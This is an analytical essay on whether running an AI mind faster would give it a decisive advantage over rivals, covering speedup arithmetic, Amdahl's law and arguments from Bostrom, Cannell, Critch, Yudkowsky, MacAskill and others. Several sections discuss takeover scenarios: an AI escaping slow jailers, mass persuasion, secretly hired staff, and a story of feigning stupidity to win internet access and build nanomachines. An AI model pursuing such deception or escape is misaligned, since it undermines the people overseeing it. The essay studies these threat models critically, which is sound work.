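# Accelerated Thinking in AI: Whether It Would Give a Decisive Advantage and Whether an AI Would Want It

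## What it means to run a mind faster

Accelerated thinking means running a mind on a computer so that it does more thinking in an hour than a human brain could. Nobody has yet run a human-like mind this way. But electronic circuits switch far faster than neurons fire, and philosophers and computer scientists have asked for decades what would happen if a machine could use that difference to fit a year of thinking into a day.

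Writers on accelerated AI have mostly asked whether such an AI could overpower its rivals, and whether it would choose to run so fast if that meant isolation, an outside world that seemed hardly to move, and perhaps a need for sleep every few minutes of outside time.

Faster thinking could give an AI a decisive advantage without the AI wanting it, and an AI could want it without gaining such an advantage. Suppose a year of thought per day were enough to beat any rival. A mind with human feelings might still find the silence unbearable and turn the speed down. Or suppose an AI wants as much thinking time as possible because it has many theorems to prove, but its contest with rivals depends on factories and fuel. It would run fast and gain little power from doing so. The AI also may not control its own speed. At present, the companies that operate AI systems decide how fast they run, so an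 AI's preference matters only to the extent that it has a say in that decision.

### Measuring the speedup

Let the speedup factor, k, be the number of hours of thinking, measured at human pace, that a system does in one hour of clock time. Clock time is time as the outside world measures it. Subjective time is time measured by the amount of thinking a mind does, so subjective time equals k multiplied by clock time. Small changes in how one writes k hide very large changes in what it means:

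| Speedup factor (k) | One second outside | One hour outside | One day outside | Clock time for one subjective year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | 10 hours | 10 days | 36.5 days |
| 365 | about 6 minutes | about 15 days | 1 year | 1 day |
| 1,000 | about 17 minutes | about 42 days | about 2.7 years | about 8.8 hours |
| 1,000,000 | about 11.6 days | about 114 years | about 2,740 years | about 32 seconds |

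"Subjective" time here refers to the amount of thinking done, so a year's worth of chess analysis counts as a subjective year whether or not the machine feels anything while doing it. Felt duration, which is how long an experience seems to last to the one who has it, is a separate matter. In *Welfare and Felt Duration*, Mogensen distinguishes it even from a person's beliefs about how much time has passed.

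Speed is also relative. Sandberg (2018) points out in *There is plenty of time at the bottom* that if everything sped up equally, nothing would change. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, the computer scientist Hutter (2012) applies this to minds living in a virtual world. If the minds and their world speed up together, the minds notice nothing unless they can observe the real world, which they would see slow down.

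The standard term for a very fast mind is "speed superintelligence," from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014) defines it as a system that can do everything a human intellect can do, but "much faster." Bostrom means faster by multiple orders of magnitude, so k = 10 is too slow and the term begins to apply somewhere around k = 365. His simplest example is a whole-brain emulation, a computer model of a particular brain detailed enough to think and behave as that brain would. Running the model on faster hardware would make the same person think faster.

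Bostrom estimates that at k = 10,000, an emulation could write a PhD thesis in an afternoon. The arithmetic supports this, since four hours would be 40,000 hours for the emulation, or about four and a half years without a break. He also imagines the emulation watching a friend's dropped teacup fall toward the carpet over several hours. That is somewhat too long, because a teacup takes about 0.45 seconds to fall a metre, which would be about 75 minutes for the emulation.

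### Faster, better, more numerous, quicker to learn

Claims about fast minds are often convincing because they also assume other improvements. An AI might think better than people do, run as many copies, or learn more from the same data. Any of these could accompany greater speed, but they are separate from it, and anyone whose argument depends on one should say so.

Thinking faster is different from thinking better. Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, imagined running a dog's mind at very high speed and doubted that a thousand years of dog life would add up to any human insight. Bostrom uses a separate term, quality superintelligence, for a system that is at least as fast as a human mind and whose thinking is vastly better in quality. Some tasks also limit how much speed can help. In Hutter's example of a world that consists only of tic-tac-toe, an agent that already plays perfectly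 gains nothing from a faster processor except finishing sooner.

Speed and intelligence are harder to tell apart when there is a deadline. Many search and planning programs give better answers the longer they run, so a faster machine will seem more intelligent to anyone waiting for its answer. A chess player who has an hour to think while the opponent has a minute will usually seem more talented. Hutter accepts this but adds that on realistic problems, especially learning problems, many such programs stop improving well short of the best answer.

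Running more copies of a mind is different from running one faster. Bostrom calls a large number of smaller intellects a collective superintelligence if their joint performance vastly outstrips anything that exists now. What copies can do depends on whether the work is serial, with steps that must follow one another, or parallel, with steps that many workers can take at once. Sandberg distinguishes the total amount of computation in a task from its critical path, the longest chain of steps in which each needs the result of the one before. Extra processors can cut the time needed down toward the time the critical path takes, but never below it. Adding up a long list of numbers has a short critical path because processors can add different pairs of numbers at the same time and pass the results on. Calculating how three bodies move under one another's gravity has a long critical path because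 each position depends on the last.

If a task takes 1,000 hours of thinking and 200 of those hours must be done in sequence, a million copies at human speed need at least 200 hours, while one mind at k = 1,000 needs one hour. *Superintelligence 5*, a discussion post for a reading group on Bostrom's book, argues more generally that a comparably fast single mind can do at least as well as any collective, since it needs no division of labour and wastes little on communication. For example, a person at ten times normal speed finds a fact online ten times sooner, while ten ordinary people searching at once find it only a bit sooner than one. A natural objection is that groups contain people with different knowledge and different approaches. The post replies that a fast mind could try varied approaches one after another. This is right about approaches but less convincing about knowledge, because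 a mind that lacks a fact does not acquire it by thinking quickly.

Sample efficiency is how much a system learns from a given amount of data, as distinct from how fast it processes the data. People conflate the two when they call somebody a "fast learner." Suppose a doctor can recognise a rare disease after seeing five cases, where most of her colleagues need fifty. If her hospital admits one case a month, she will need five months. At k = 1,000 she would still need five months, and would wait about eighty subjective years between patients.

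A rough formula shows why. Suppose a learner needs n examples, which arrive at a rate of r per hour, and studying them takes W hours of thought at human speed. At k times human speed, learning takes at least n/r hours or W/k hours of clock time, whichever is longer. Raising k shrinks only W/k. Once W/k falls below n/r, the learner needs either fewer examples (a smaller n) or a faster supply of them (a larger r) to learn sooner. In Hutter's description of the same effect, an agent that speeds up while its environment does not is, from its own point of view, "deprived of information."

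This applies even to vision. A camera that takes frames a thousand times as often collects a thousandth of the light in each frame, so, as Sandberg says, the world is dim and noisy to fast sensors.

This needs two qualifications. First, a mind with more time per observation can reflect on each one longer and may learn more from it, so speed can partly replace sample efficiency, though Hutter suspects a limit to how much anyone can do with a fixed amount of information. Second, some learners make their own data. A program that learns a game by playing against itself gets more games when it runs faster, so r rises along with k. The important distinction is between self-contained work, which a mind can finish inside the computer, and outside-bound work, which must wait for people, machines, experiments or signals running at ordinary speed. Proving a theorem is mostly self-contained, while testing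 a drug is mostly outside-bound. One of the main disagreements is over how much of what matters in a struggle for power falls into each category.

### Power and motive

The usual term for the ability to overpower all rivals is Bostrom's "decisive strategic advantage", a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. More loosely, it is a lead large enough for its holder to gain lasting control over all rivals. It requires more than the power to destroy, since an AI that wiped out both its rivals and itself would have caused a catastrophe without holding such an advantage.

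Whether an advantage is decisive also depends on circumstances. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* gives the example of a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 but might not be enough today. Likewise, an AI at k = 1,000 has a large speed advantage over human rivals but none over another AI at k = 1,000.

Philosophers distinguish final goals, which an agent values for their own sake, from instrumental reasons, which are reasons to do something because it helps achieve a final goal. An AI whose final goal is to find proofs has an instrumental reason to think faster if that produces proofs sooner, even if it doesn't value speed itself. A mind that values company for its own sake has a reason to stay near the pace of its friends. Their reasons can differ in this way even at the same value of k, so we can't say whether an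 AI would want to run fast without knowing something about what else it wants.

### Where the idea comes from

Vinge's 1993 essay for a NASA-sponsored symposium raises both questions. He was arguing that nobody could keep a superhuman machine locked up. A person confined to their house by masters who think a million times more slowly would, he thought, surely find a way out over some years of their own time. He called this kind of fast thinker "weakly superhuman" and said it would probably burn out within a few weeks of outside time. At a millionfold speedup, three weeks is more than 57,000 years, which would leave plenty of time to escape first. Vinge gives no calculation for the burnout, and the closest he comes to a reason is a later remark that a mind that never grows would, after a few thousand years, look more like a repeating tape loop than a person.

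In 1996, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that AIs could design faster computers, which would then speed up the AIs' own work. Hutter quotes the argument and traces it back to the mathematician Ray Solomonoff in 1985. Yudkowsky assumed that computing speed doubles after every two years of work by chip designers. If AIs of human ability take over the designing, the first doubling takes two years. The AIs then run twice as fast, so their next two years of work take one year by the clock, the following two take six months, and so on. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to four years, by which point speed is infinite. Hutter expects physics to prevent that. The bigger weakness, which matters before physical limits do, is that the sum includes only the designers' thinking time and not the time needed to build chip factories.

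From 2008, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued at length over whether AI could take off fast enough for a single project to get far ahead of everyone else. *Superintelligence 6*, another post from the same reading group, notes that Hanson's review of Bostrom's book again found it implausible that one project would quickly match the capacity of the whole world. Hanson did not object to the idea of fast minds itself, and his 2016 book describes a society of emulated people who run at different speeds and form social ranks based on speed.

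In *Superintelligence*, a short answer to the website Edge's annual question, Bostrom (2009) called faster processing the most obvious advantage of machines, but thought better architectures and learning algorithms might be more important.

A recent version of the claim appears in *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. It compares transistors, which switch billions of times a second, with neurons, which fire about a hundred times a second, a ratio of at least ten million. If the work of each neural spike takes a thousand transistor operations in sequence, the speedup is still ten thousand. The supplement offers this as an illustration of what physics permits and lists improvements in the quality of thought separately. The argument is a fair one about what is possible, but it doesn't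 cover what such a machine would cost or whether anyone knows how to build one.

Much of this discussion pictured human brains running on fast computers, partly because the brain was the only working example of general intelligence, and copying it looked like a way to build a thinking machine without first understanding thought. Much of Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) concerns the brain's processing power and how neuroscience might supply the software. Vinge had a further reason to expect speed. He thought the software would take many false starts, so that by the time it worked, hardware would have overtaken the brain and the first machine minds would have computing power to spare. Emulation also makes for a simple thought experiment because it holds the mind fixed and changes only k, which is presumably why Bostrom found speed superintelligence the easiest form to analyse.

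The systems that companies have built so far are mostly language models. Developers train them on enormous amounts of text, and they produce output one token at a time, a token being a unit of text somewhat shorter than an average word. They already write much faster than people do, but their speedup is harder to define than an emulation's. An emulation has an obvious k because we can compare it with its human original. For a language model, somebody has to choose a task and divide the time a person takes by the time the model takes, so k depends on the task.

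The difference between an emulated person and a language model matters even more for the question of motive. An emulated person would need company and sleep, as humans do, unless somebody edited those needs out. A language model may have neither need. It also learns differently. Developers usually fix a model's weights, its internal settings, before deploying it, so what it picks up during a job stays in its working text or in saved notes. A year of subjective time would change an emulated person the way a year changes anyone, but a language model with fixed weights could do a year's worth of thinking and start its next job with the same weights.

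## The view that faster thinking alone would be decisive

Several writers believe that an AI could overpower its rivals largely by thinking faster than they do. None of them sets out the whole argument in one place, but put together it has four steps:

1. The speedup is large, with k in the thousands or more.
2. Much of the work that wins power is self-contained, so the AI can do it at its own pace.
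3. The AI's rivals stay slow.
4. The AI turns its results into power before anyone responds.

Yudkowsky, Soares and the AI researcher Andrew Critch argue that AI could think much faster than humans because transistors are much faster than neurons. Jacob Cannell, who wrote about fast artificial brains in 2011, tried to work out what such a mind could get done on its own. The philosopher William MacAskill and his co-author Fin Moorhouse explain why human rivals would stay slow. Support for the claim that results become power in time comes mostly from imagined cases, such as Vinge's prisoner with slow-thinking jailers and a short story by Yudkowsky.

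Suppose a plan for taking power requires S hours of thinking at human pace and E hours of waiting for the outside world, and rivals need R hours to notice the plan and stop it. If the thinking and the waiting don't overlap, an AI that thinks k times as fast as a human succeeds when S/k + E is less than R. At k = 1,000, a plan with ten years of thinking and thirty days of waiting takes about 34 days. At k = 1,000,000, the thinking takes about five minutes, but the plan still takes thirty days (computer engineers call this pattern Amdahl's law). Either speed is enough if rivals need six months to respond, but if they need only a week, no speed is enough because the waiting alone takes longer than that. So anyone who thinks speed is decisive has to believe that the waiting is short or that rivals are very slow to react.

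### Cannell's artificial cortex

In *Fast Minds and Slow Computers* (2011), an essay on the forum LessWrong, Cannell imagined that engineers understood the brain's circuits well enough to copy them in hardware. They would use memristors, electronic components that he considered close analogues of synapses, the connections between neurons. He estimated that the roughly 100 trillion needed for a brain would cost around $200,000 at the memory prices he expected. Because such circuits switch billions of times a second, the artificial cortex could think a million times faster than a biological one, living through a subjective year about every 30 seconds. It might draw a megawatt of power and cost millions of dollars once engineers had solved the problem of moving data within it.

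Cannell then asked what the mind could do with all this time, and concluded that designing new processors or working out how proteins fold would be impractical. To a mind at k = 1,000,000, every other machine seems a million times slower. A workstation running at a gigahertz, a billion cycles per second, seems to run at a kilohertz. Compiling even a simple program, or translating it into a form the computer can run, takes a subjective year. A screen that refreshes 60 times a second shows a new image every four and a half subjective hours, so the mind is in effect sitting in a dark room with a very slow text terminal.

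He didn't think the mind would gain much by escaping onto the internet either. A copy would need many thousands of graphics processors, and writing and debugging the software would take hundreds of subjective years. The result would be one poor copy that thinks at ordinary human speed.

This describes well how engineering would feel to the mind, but rivals care about how long the work takes by the clock. The half-minute compile takes half a minute for a human programmer too. Suppose a software project takes 950 hours of thought and 50 hours of waiting for computers. A person would need 1,000 hours and Cannell's mind just over 50, a twentyfold advantage. That is far less than a millionfold, but it would still be enormous in any competition between software companies. Cannell also assumed that the mind's tools would stay slow. Whoever could build a cortex like this could probably use the same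 components to build much better parallel computers, which would let the mind run many jobs at once.

Cannell rejected engineering as the route to power and had the mind write books instead, which it could do even on a slow terminal. Its internet connection would feel like early-1990s dial-up, but that would be enough for reading much of the world's knowledge as text. It could master psychology, linguistics, marketing and the history of religions, and then write a book every subjective year, which is one every 30 seconds of real time, or about a million a year. As a precedent, Cannell cited the founding of Islam, where a book that came from one man thinking at normal speed helped turn a nomadic people into a world power. He accepted that no single argument would convince everybody, but he thought there must be some message, written specifically for each person, that would convince them.

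Writing a book is self-contained work, but persuading someone with it depends on the reader. If a reader takes six hours to finish the book, the author waits almost 700 subjective years to find out what they thought of it. The author also can't tailor a message to a stranger without learning something about them, and that information arrives at the speed of the outside world. A million books a year would also have to compete for the same limited supply of readers. Still, the waits in persuasion are short in clock time. People can read something and change their minds in an afternoon, while a chip factory takes years to build.

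### How much faster persuasion achieves

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides good experimental evidence on part of Cannell's proposal. It reports four experiments in which 6,923 people in Britain held 18,978 text conversations. Each person talked to either an AI model or a human, without being told which, while a control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. In three of the experiments, the persuader argued for a position on a British policy question, such as keeping the monarchy or banning social media for under-16s, and the researchers measured people's attitudes on a 100-point scale before and after.

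The human persuaders, who could earn cash bonuses of up to £1,000 for doing well, included winners of an online persuasion tournament, debaters from world championships and professional canvassers. AI beat every group. The canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations, moved people 6.9 points further than the control conversation did. The AI moved people 5.9 points further than the canvassers did, so its effect was nearly twice as large. Coaching the debaters, partly by letting them practise against the AI that had beaten them, didn't close the gap. In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, and the AI was more than three times as effective at raising money as canvassers from a firm that had worked for the charity for years.

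The most relevant result for the question of speed came from slowing the AI down. Hackenburg and colleagues limited some of the models to messages of about 51 words, sent after a wait of about 92 seconds, to match the debaters. The coached debaters could then tie with it. The number of checkable factual claims it made fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and across all the groups, human and AI, the number of such claims closely tracked how far people moved. Inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones. So the AI seems to have won mostly by writing more in the time available. (The chat software may have exaggerated this a little, because the humans couldn't paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply.)

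This result supports the view that speed can win a contest even when the thinker is no better, but it doesn't show that much greater speed would win by much more. Language models already write faster than people can read, and once a reader has as many facts as they can take in during a 14-minute conversation, a higher k can't add any. Cannell, however, had in mind years of thought behind each message. The experiment doesn't test that, because the throttled AI's extra seconds were an imposed delay, not extra time to think.

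Winning these conversations also falls far short of gaining control over anyone. The participants had volunteered for paid surveys, nobody argued the other side to them, and the most they could give away was a pound. When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed them again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on attitudes was much smaller but still detectable, and its effect on donations had disappeared. A lasting takeover by persuasion would require officials, soldiers and engineers to disobey orders, often against their own interests, for months while other people told them to stop. An AI also can't persuade people it can't reach, and platforms may well tighten their identity checks.

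The rivals could use persuasive AI as well. An earlier study tested what makes conversational AI persuasive, with nearly 77,000 participants and, according to *How do AI models persuade?* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), 19 models and more than 700 political issues. In the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025), the lead researcher reports that developers can tune very small, widely available models to persuade as well as the largest ones. If that remains true, an AI that relied on persuasion would soon face equally persuasive opponents.

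A more modest version of Cannell's plan seems stronger to me, because the AI may need to win over only a handful of people rather than the public.

 Vinge's prisoner only has to talk round his jailers, and an AI with money could hire staff who never learn whom they work for.

### Slow hands

Critch's *Slow motion videos as AI risk intuition pumps* draws on about twelve years of trying to convince people that AI could end humanity. They kept asking him for a single story of how it would happen, then thought of a way to prevent whichever one he told. So he began with speed. He tells people that transistors are ten million times faster than brain cells, and shows them a slow-motion film of a crowd in which almost nobody seems to move. Then he asks them to imagine AI systems all over the world making decisions for ten million subjective years while humans live through one. Human civilisation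 doesn't show much regard for plants, and to those systems people would be more like plants or rocks.

Critch had tried this comparison on around 30 people, showing half of them the film, and found that it made them more thoughtful. This is informal evidence that the comparison is persuasive, not that it is accurate. One reader calculated from the frame rates that the film slows people down only about 26 times. In a way this helps Critch, because it means humans look like statues at a speedup far below ten million times.

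The main objection in the replies to Critch is that thinking ten million times faster doesn't let anyone act ten million times faster. Motors and other actuators, which move a machine's parts, have a natural pace beyond which they become hard to control. The energy of a moving object rises with the square of its speed, so moving a drone 100 times faster takes at least 10,000 times the energy, which is more than existing drones were built to withstand. Signals also can't travel faster than light, so a message to the far side of the Earth takes at least 67 milliseconds, which is more than a week for a mind at k = 10,000,000.

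Critch's defenders lowered the assumed speedup to around 100 and argued that most of his conclusion still holds. One compared a war between humans and an AI at that speed to a war in which one side gets only four days a year. Others noted that a fast mind can hold a thousand phone calls at once by switching between them, earn money from a thousand jobs, and send an employee wherever it needs a body. These are good replies to the claim that an AI without hands is harmless. However, a thousand copies at ordinary speed could make the same calls, so these are arguments for having a lot of thinking capacity, whether or not it comes from speed.

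Yudkowsky had already suggested a different answer to the problem of slow hands, which is to use them once to build faster ones. *That Alien Message* (Yudkowsky, 2008) tells a story in which humanity is the fast thinker. People have an average IQ of 140, and they see the stars begin to flicker in a code, one bit per second. The flickering delivers about four million bits over a month and a half, stops, and starts again ten years later. Each burst turns out to be a single frame of video from another universe, whose inhabitants live vastly more slowly and are running ours as a simulation. By the third frame, physicists have a decent theory of how objects in that universe move.

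Eventually the aliens teach the humans to reply. The humans pretend to be stupid, study the aliens' psychology and persuade them to grant internet access. They spend about a century solving the aliens' equivalent of protein folding, send orders to laboratories, and pay an unsuspecting alien to mix some vials that arrive in the mail. The contents assemble themselves into tiny machines, which build better machines. After three alien days, or half a billion human years, the humans can finally act at a speed that suits them.

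Those figures imply a k of about 60 billion. At that speed, light travels only five millimetres in a subjective second, so a brain-sized mind could not work that fast under our physics. The exaggeration matters little, because most of the plan's clock time is spent on conversations and laboratory orders, and a mind at k = 1,000,000 would have to wait for those too. A more serious problem is that the humans have much more than speed. They are an entire civilisation, brighter than ours and with many Einsteins, and their opponents' Einsteins might only match the humans' undergraduates. The story is therefore better evidence for what speed, numbers and intelligence could do together than for what speed could do alone.

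It also requires the molecular machines to work without a long series of failed attempts. Yudkowsky defends this by arguing that people learn far less from their observations than they could. He thinks a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have come up with general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame, though perhaps not as the most likely one. He accepts that there is a limit, since each bit of data can be expected to rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, but says it is very far away. However, it is easier to come up with the right hypothesis than to know that it is right. Picking out one working design from a million equally likely ones takes at least 20 bits of evidence, however long the designer thinks. Whether the plan takes days or years probably depends on whether an AI could find that evidence in existing scientific papers or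 would have to run new experiments.

In *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue from history that strong superiority in even one or two respects "may suffice for a decisive advantage." They write that groups of humans have repeatedly used fairly small leads in science, technology and planning to dominate others, and they give the Spanish conquistadors as an example. The Spaniards had the same kind of brains as the people they conquered. A mind that thinks 10,000 times faster than humans would have a large lead.

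The example supports the case for speed less than it seems to, because the conquistadors had steel, horses and guns, and smallpox killed a large part of the population they were fighting. An AI that only thought faster would still have to acquire comparable material advantages. However, much of Cortés's army consisted of local allies he had won over, which is close to what Cannell and the replies to Critch describe. A more general problem is that people remember the conquests that worked, but knowing how often a small lead is enough would require counting the failed expeditions too.

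### Awake for 1 hour 40 minutes a day

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) gives the most careful defence of the claim that rivals stay slow. In its thought experiment, everything that happened between 1925 and 2025 is squeezed into ten years. The Cuban Missile Crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert later wrote that they would have taken a much riskier course if they had been forced to decide within 24 hours.

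In reality, research can speed up even though people can't, which MacAskill and Moorhouse call asymmetric acceleration. For people, a tenfold acceleration would be like technology advancing at its usual rate while everyone was awake for only 1 hour and 40 minutes a day. A thousandfold acceleration would be like being awake for one minute a day.

Institutions can be even slower than the people in them. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that the American drug regulator held a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out, possibly because it has to announce such meetings at least 15 days in advance. For a mind at k = 365, those 15 days are 15 years. Delays like this make it quite plausible that a government would take weeks or months to react to a fast AI, at least if the AI did nothing that looked like an emergency.

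This strongly supports the claim that human decisions would lag, but gives less support to the idea that speed alone would be decisive. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the acceleration to come from rapid growth in the total amount of AI research, which includes running more and better systems. They also expect mostly self-contained fields, such as mathematics, computer science and computational biology, to speed up more than particle physics and drug development, which need slow or expensive experiments.

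Humans might also have fast AIs of their own. A government could have automated systems watch its networks and respond without waiting for a meeting. R would then be minutes in some areas, such as computer security, and remain months in others, such as passing a law. Human slowness would also delay the AI wherever its plan depends on people. If its engineers, suppliers and lab technicians are in effect awake for one minute a day, it has to wait for them just as its opponents do.

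### Would a fast dog be any cleverer?

Vinge used the fast dog to question the idea that more thinking time must eventually produce better results. If speeding up a dog's mind gives it no human insight, perhaps speeding up a person's mind wouldn't give them whatever it takes to dominate the world either. Vinge thought that "strong superhumanity" would be more than a faster human-equivalent mind, and that the best guesses about the future should start from that difference.

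The usual reply is that the case for speed starts from a mind of human quality. Dogs wouldn't do science at any speed, but humans, given enough time, went from stone tools to nuclear weapons with roughly the same brains. Vinge would probably accept this reply, since the prisoner he was sure could escape had only a human-level mind. The original version of his essay, *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), also says that a dog's mind might be a different matter if somebody "cleverly rewired" it before speeding it up. A fast mind that could improve its own design would be like the rewired dog, but it would owe its success partly to the better design.

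However, the reply is incomplete. Getting from stone tools to nuclear weapons took many generations of people with different ideas and constant contact with the physical world. A single human mind that thought for ten thousand years in isolation might do brilliant mathematics, or it might spend most of that time building on an early mistake. "Human-level" therefore has to include the ability to notice when one is stuck and to keep a very long project on course. An accurate emulation of a capable scientist would start with as much of this ability as the scientist had. A language model has to be tested for it, because a model that can't solve a problem after an hour of work may just reach the same dead end sooner when it runs faster.

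## The view that the outside world limits the advantage

Even an AI that never got stuck on a problem would have to wait for the outside world. Cells need time to divide, people need time to answer messages, and factories take years to build. Several writers think these delays would cancel most of the apparent advantage of faster thinking, though they disagree about how much would be left.

### Kelly's "thinkism"

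Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, gives the bluntest version of this view. *Thinkism* (Kelly, 2008) responds to people who expected a "Singularity", a runaway burst of technological progress that begins once machines can improve themselves. It quotes one of their scenarios, in which an AI gets from folding proteins to its first tiny machine in a matter of days. The AI follows much the same plan as in Yudkowsky's story about the slow aliens. Kelly predicts that "not much" will happen the day after such an AI appears.

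He thought the AI might well exist by 2045, but he objects that the scenario treats hard problems as if enough thought would solve them, a belief he calls thinkism. He argues that nobody could work out how the human body functions just by reading and thinking about every scientific paper, because the papers don't contain enough data. Someone has to run the missing experiments, and experiments on living things take days, months or years. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Simulations can run fast, but someone has to check them against the real thing, which doesn't speed up.

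Kelly's argument doesn't fully support his conclusion that readers can relax. He expects AI to speed up discovery, perhaps significantly, but doesn't estimate by how much. If one country's weapons research went ten times as fast as its neighbour's, the neighbour would have good reason to worry. His examples also come from slow fields of science. Ageing takes decades to study because people take decades to age, but finding a flaw in software doesn't require experiments on living cells.

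### Fewer, faster and smaller experiments

Michael Anissimov's *Think Twice* (2013), a long reply to Kelly, splits the dispute into the questions of how much data a conclusion needs and whether experiments can go faster than people are used to.

Anissimov argues that people often have enough data long before they draw the conclusion. The ancient Egyptians, Greeks and Romans had everything they needed for a hot-air balloon, but the first recorded flight was in 1783. Greek craftsmen built the Antikythera mechanism, an astronomical calculator with about 30 bronze gears, around 100 BC, and nobody made anything as complex for more than 1,400 years. He also cites a study in which half the participants recognised Napoleon from a picture of 6 by 7 pixels, or about 168 bits. He suggests that a better thinker might learn as much from ten experiments as a worse one would from a thousand.

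The Napoleon result shows less than it seems to, because the participants already knew Napoleon's face and the 168 bits only had to distinguish it from other faces they knew. Someone who had never seen him would learn very little from 42 grey squares. The balloon is better evidence, because it shows that a useful idea can go unused for centuries. Like the conquistador example, though, it is a remembered success, and nobody knows how many equally promising ancient ideas would have failed.

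Anissimov proposes running experiments faster, making them smaller, doing many at once and choosing better ones. Laboratory robots already test 1,536 compounds at a time, using 23 nanolitres of each. An AI could drop a cell-sized grain of diamond in a microscopic vacuum chamber instead of dropping weights from the Leaning Tower of Pisa. The small version would indeed be more than 2,000 times quicker, because a fall of 56 metres takes about 3.4 seconds and a fall of a hundredth of a millimetre takes about 1.4 milliseconds. But shrinking a dish of cells doesn't make them age faster.

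Running experiments at the same time shortens a project only up to a point. Suppose a project needs 1,000 experiments that each take a month. Done one after another, they would take 83 years. If the results of each hundred determine what the next hundred should be, the project needs ten rounds and takes ten months with enough laboratories. Adding more laboratories wouldn't shorten it further, but choosing better experiments could, by reducing the number of rounds. A mind with a great deal of time to think between rounds would have a real edge in making those choices. But a rival with ordinary scientists and the same budget would benefit just as much from the extra laboratories.

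Anissimov's historical example of rapid progress has a similar problem. He thinks innovation ran perhaps three or four times faster than usual in the Second World War, with radar, jet aircraft, nuclear weapons and general-purpose computers all arriving within six years. This somewhat overstates the pace, since radar was already working when the war began. He attributes the pace to money, more scientists, harder work and large groups of brilliant people. An AI with plenty of money and copies of itself could have those advantages however fast or slowly it thought.

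Anissimov doubts that research has to move at the pace of living cells, even in biology. Chemists might build networks of reactions that imitate a cell but run faster, and a treatment for ageing might only have to clear out damage, which would not require a complete understanding of cells. Researchers would still have to check that the imitation behaves like a cell and that treated people live longer. Anissimov accepts that physical tests must confirm any model, so he and Kelly disagree about how many tests are needed and how long each must take.

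### A room where a year passes every day

*The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation*, by Gwern, asks what people would do with the chamber, a room in the Japanese cartoon *Dragon Ball Z*. Its door opens once a day, and a full year passes inside between openings, so anyone in it lives at k = 365. Gwern finds surprisingly few uses for it.

The occupants don't gain any time. They age a year while the world ages a day, and they die earlier by the calendar. Someone could come out after a few weeks with a dozen PhDs, but they would be middle-aged and would have spent their best years in something like a prison. No message or parcel gets in or out. If a researcher's hard drive fails, or they need to email a colleague to get round a problem, the fix may be a year away. Research also needs critics. A person working alone can waste months on a small mistake or reinvent something that is standard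 in another field, and the members of a group may talk each other into the same mistake.

Most of the remaining uses are in races, where a head start is worth a lot of money. Gwern reckons a few million dollars might persuade a small team to go in, since oil companies find people willing to live on rigs. Google could send programmers to clear a year's backlog of bugs from its Android phone software, and a hedge fund could send analysts with a copy of the market data. The programmers would come back a day later with a large amount of code that colleagues would still have to review, test and deliver to customers. The room could also be used to ripen cheese, or to test in about 27 years whether a clock can run for 10,000 years. Biologists could study ageing in monkeys, but someone would have to agree to spend years locked in with them. Only the ageing research seems to him capable of changing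 society.

Computers could also go into the room, and Gwern and some of his readers disagreed about this case. The room is pointless for parallel work, because 365 ordinary processors can do in a day what one processor in the room does in a year. It helps only with serial computations. Likely examples are the P-complete problems, which one machine can solve in reasonable time but which many machines working together probably can't solve dramatically faster. Linear programming, which companies use to plan production and transport, is one of these problems.

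Gwern replied that linear programs have very fast approximate solvers, and that a slightly better answer is rarely worth a year of electricity. His critics pointed to checking circuits and software for errors, where "approximately correct" is not much use. He found some work on approximate checking, but it estimates the probability that a system behaves properly, and a chip designer may want a guarantee. The critics also noted that any job that takes a day on today's machines once took a year, and that people found uses for the improvement. That seems right, although much of the improvement went to jobs that many processors could have shared. The dispute matters for a contest because a rival can match a fast mind by buying more hardware only if the work can be divided.

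Gwern sees little use for the sealed room but favours speedups for AI. An emulated brain or other AI in a computer can contact the outside world whenever it likes. At k = 365, a web page that loads in one second takes six minutes, which is irritating but much better than waiting up to a year. The AI can work on something else while it waits, or slow down if it has nothing to do. It also uses the world's power plants and chip factories instead of bringing its own supplies, which means many fast minds could run at once. People could upgrade it in ways that are impossible with a human. And it doesn't age, so it could earn the dozen PhDs without using up any of its life. Gwern suspects that people who mock the power of "brains in a box" are picturing the sealed room.

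He leaves out that the room speeds up everything inside it, including the cheese and the monkeys, whereas a fast computer speeds up only the thinking. So a fast AI wouldn't have the one use that Gwern thought might change society, and the room would be much more useful to a biologist studying ageing.

### How waiting caps the speedup

Gwern explains the room's limits with Amdahl's law, the rule behind the earlier example of a plan that takes thirty days however fast the AI thinks. He calls the work that speeds up "parallel" and the work that doesn't "serial". These labels are confusing because a long chain of reasoning is serial but can still happen entirely inside the room, so "self-contained" and "outside-bound" are clearer.

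Suppose a job takes one unit of time at human speed, and let p be the share of it that is self-contained. At k times human speed, that share takes p/k. The outside-bound share, 1 − p, takes as long as ever. The job now takes (1 − p) + p/k, so the overall speedup, S, is

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)

For a job that is 90% thinking, with k = 1,000, this gives 1 / (0.1 + 0.0009), or about 9.9. The table shows other cases.

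| Self-contained share (p) | k = 10 | k = 1,000 | k = 1,000,000 | Ceiling, 1/(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 9.2 | 91 | 100 | 100 |
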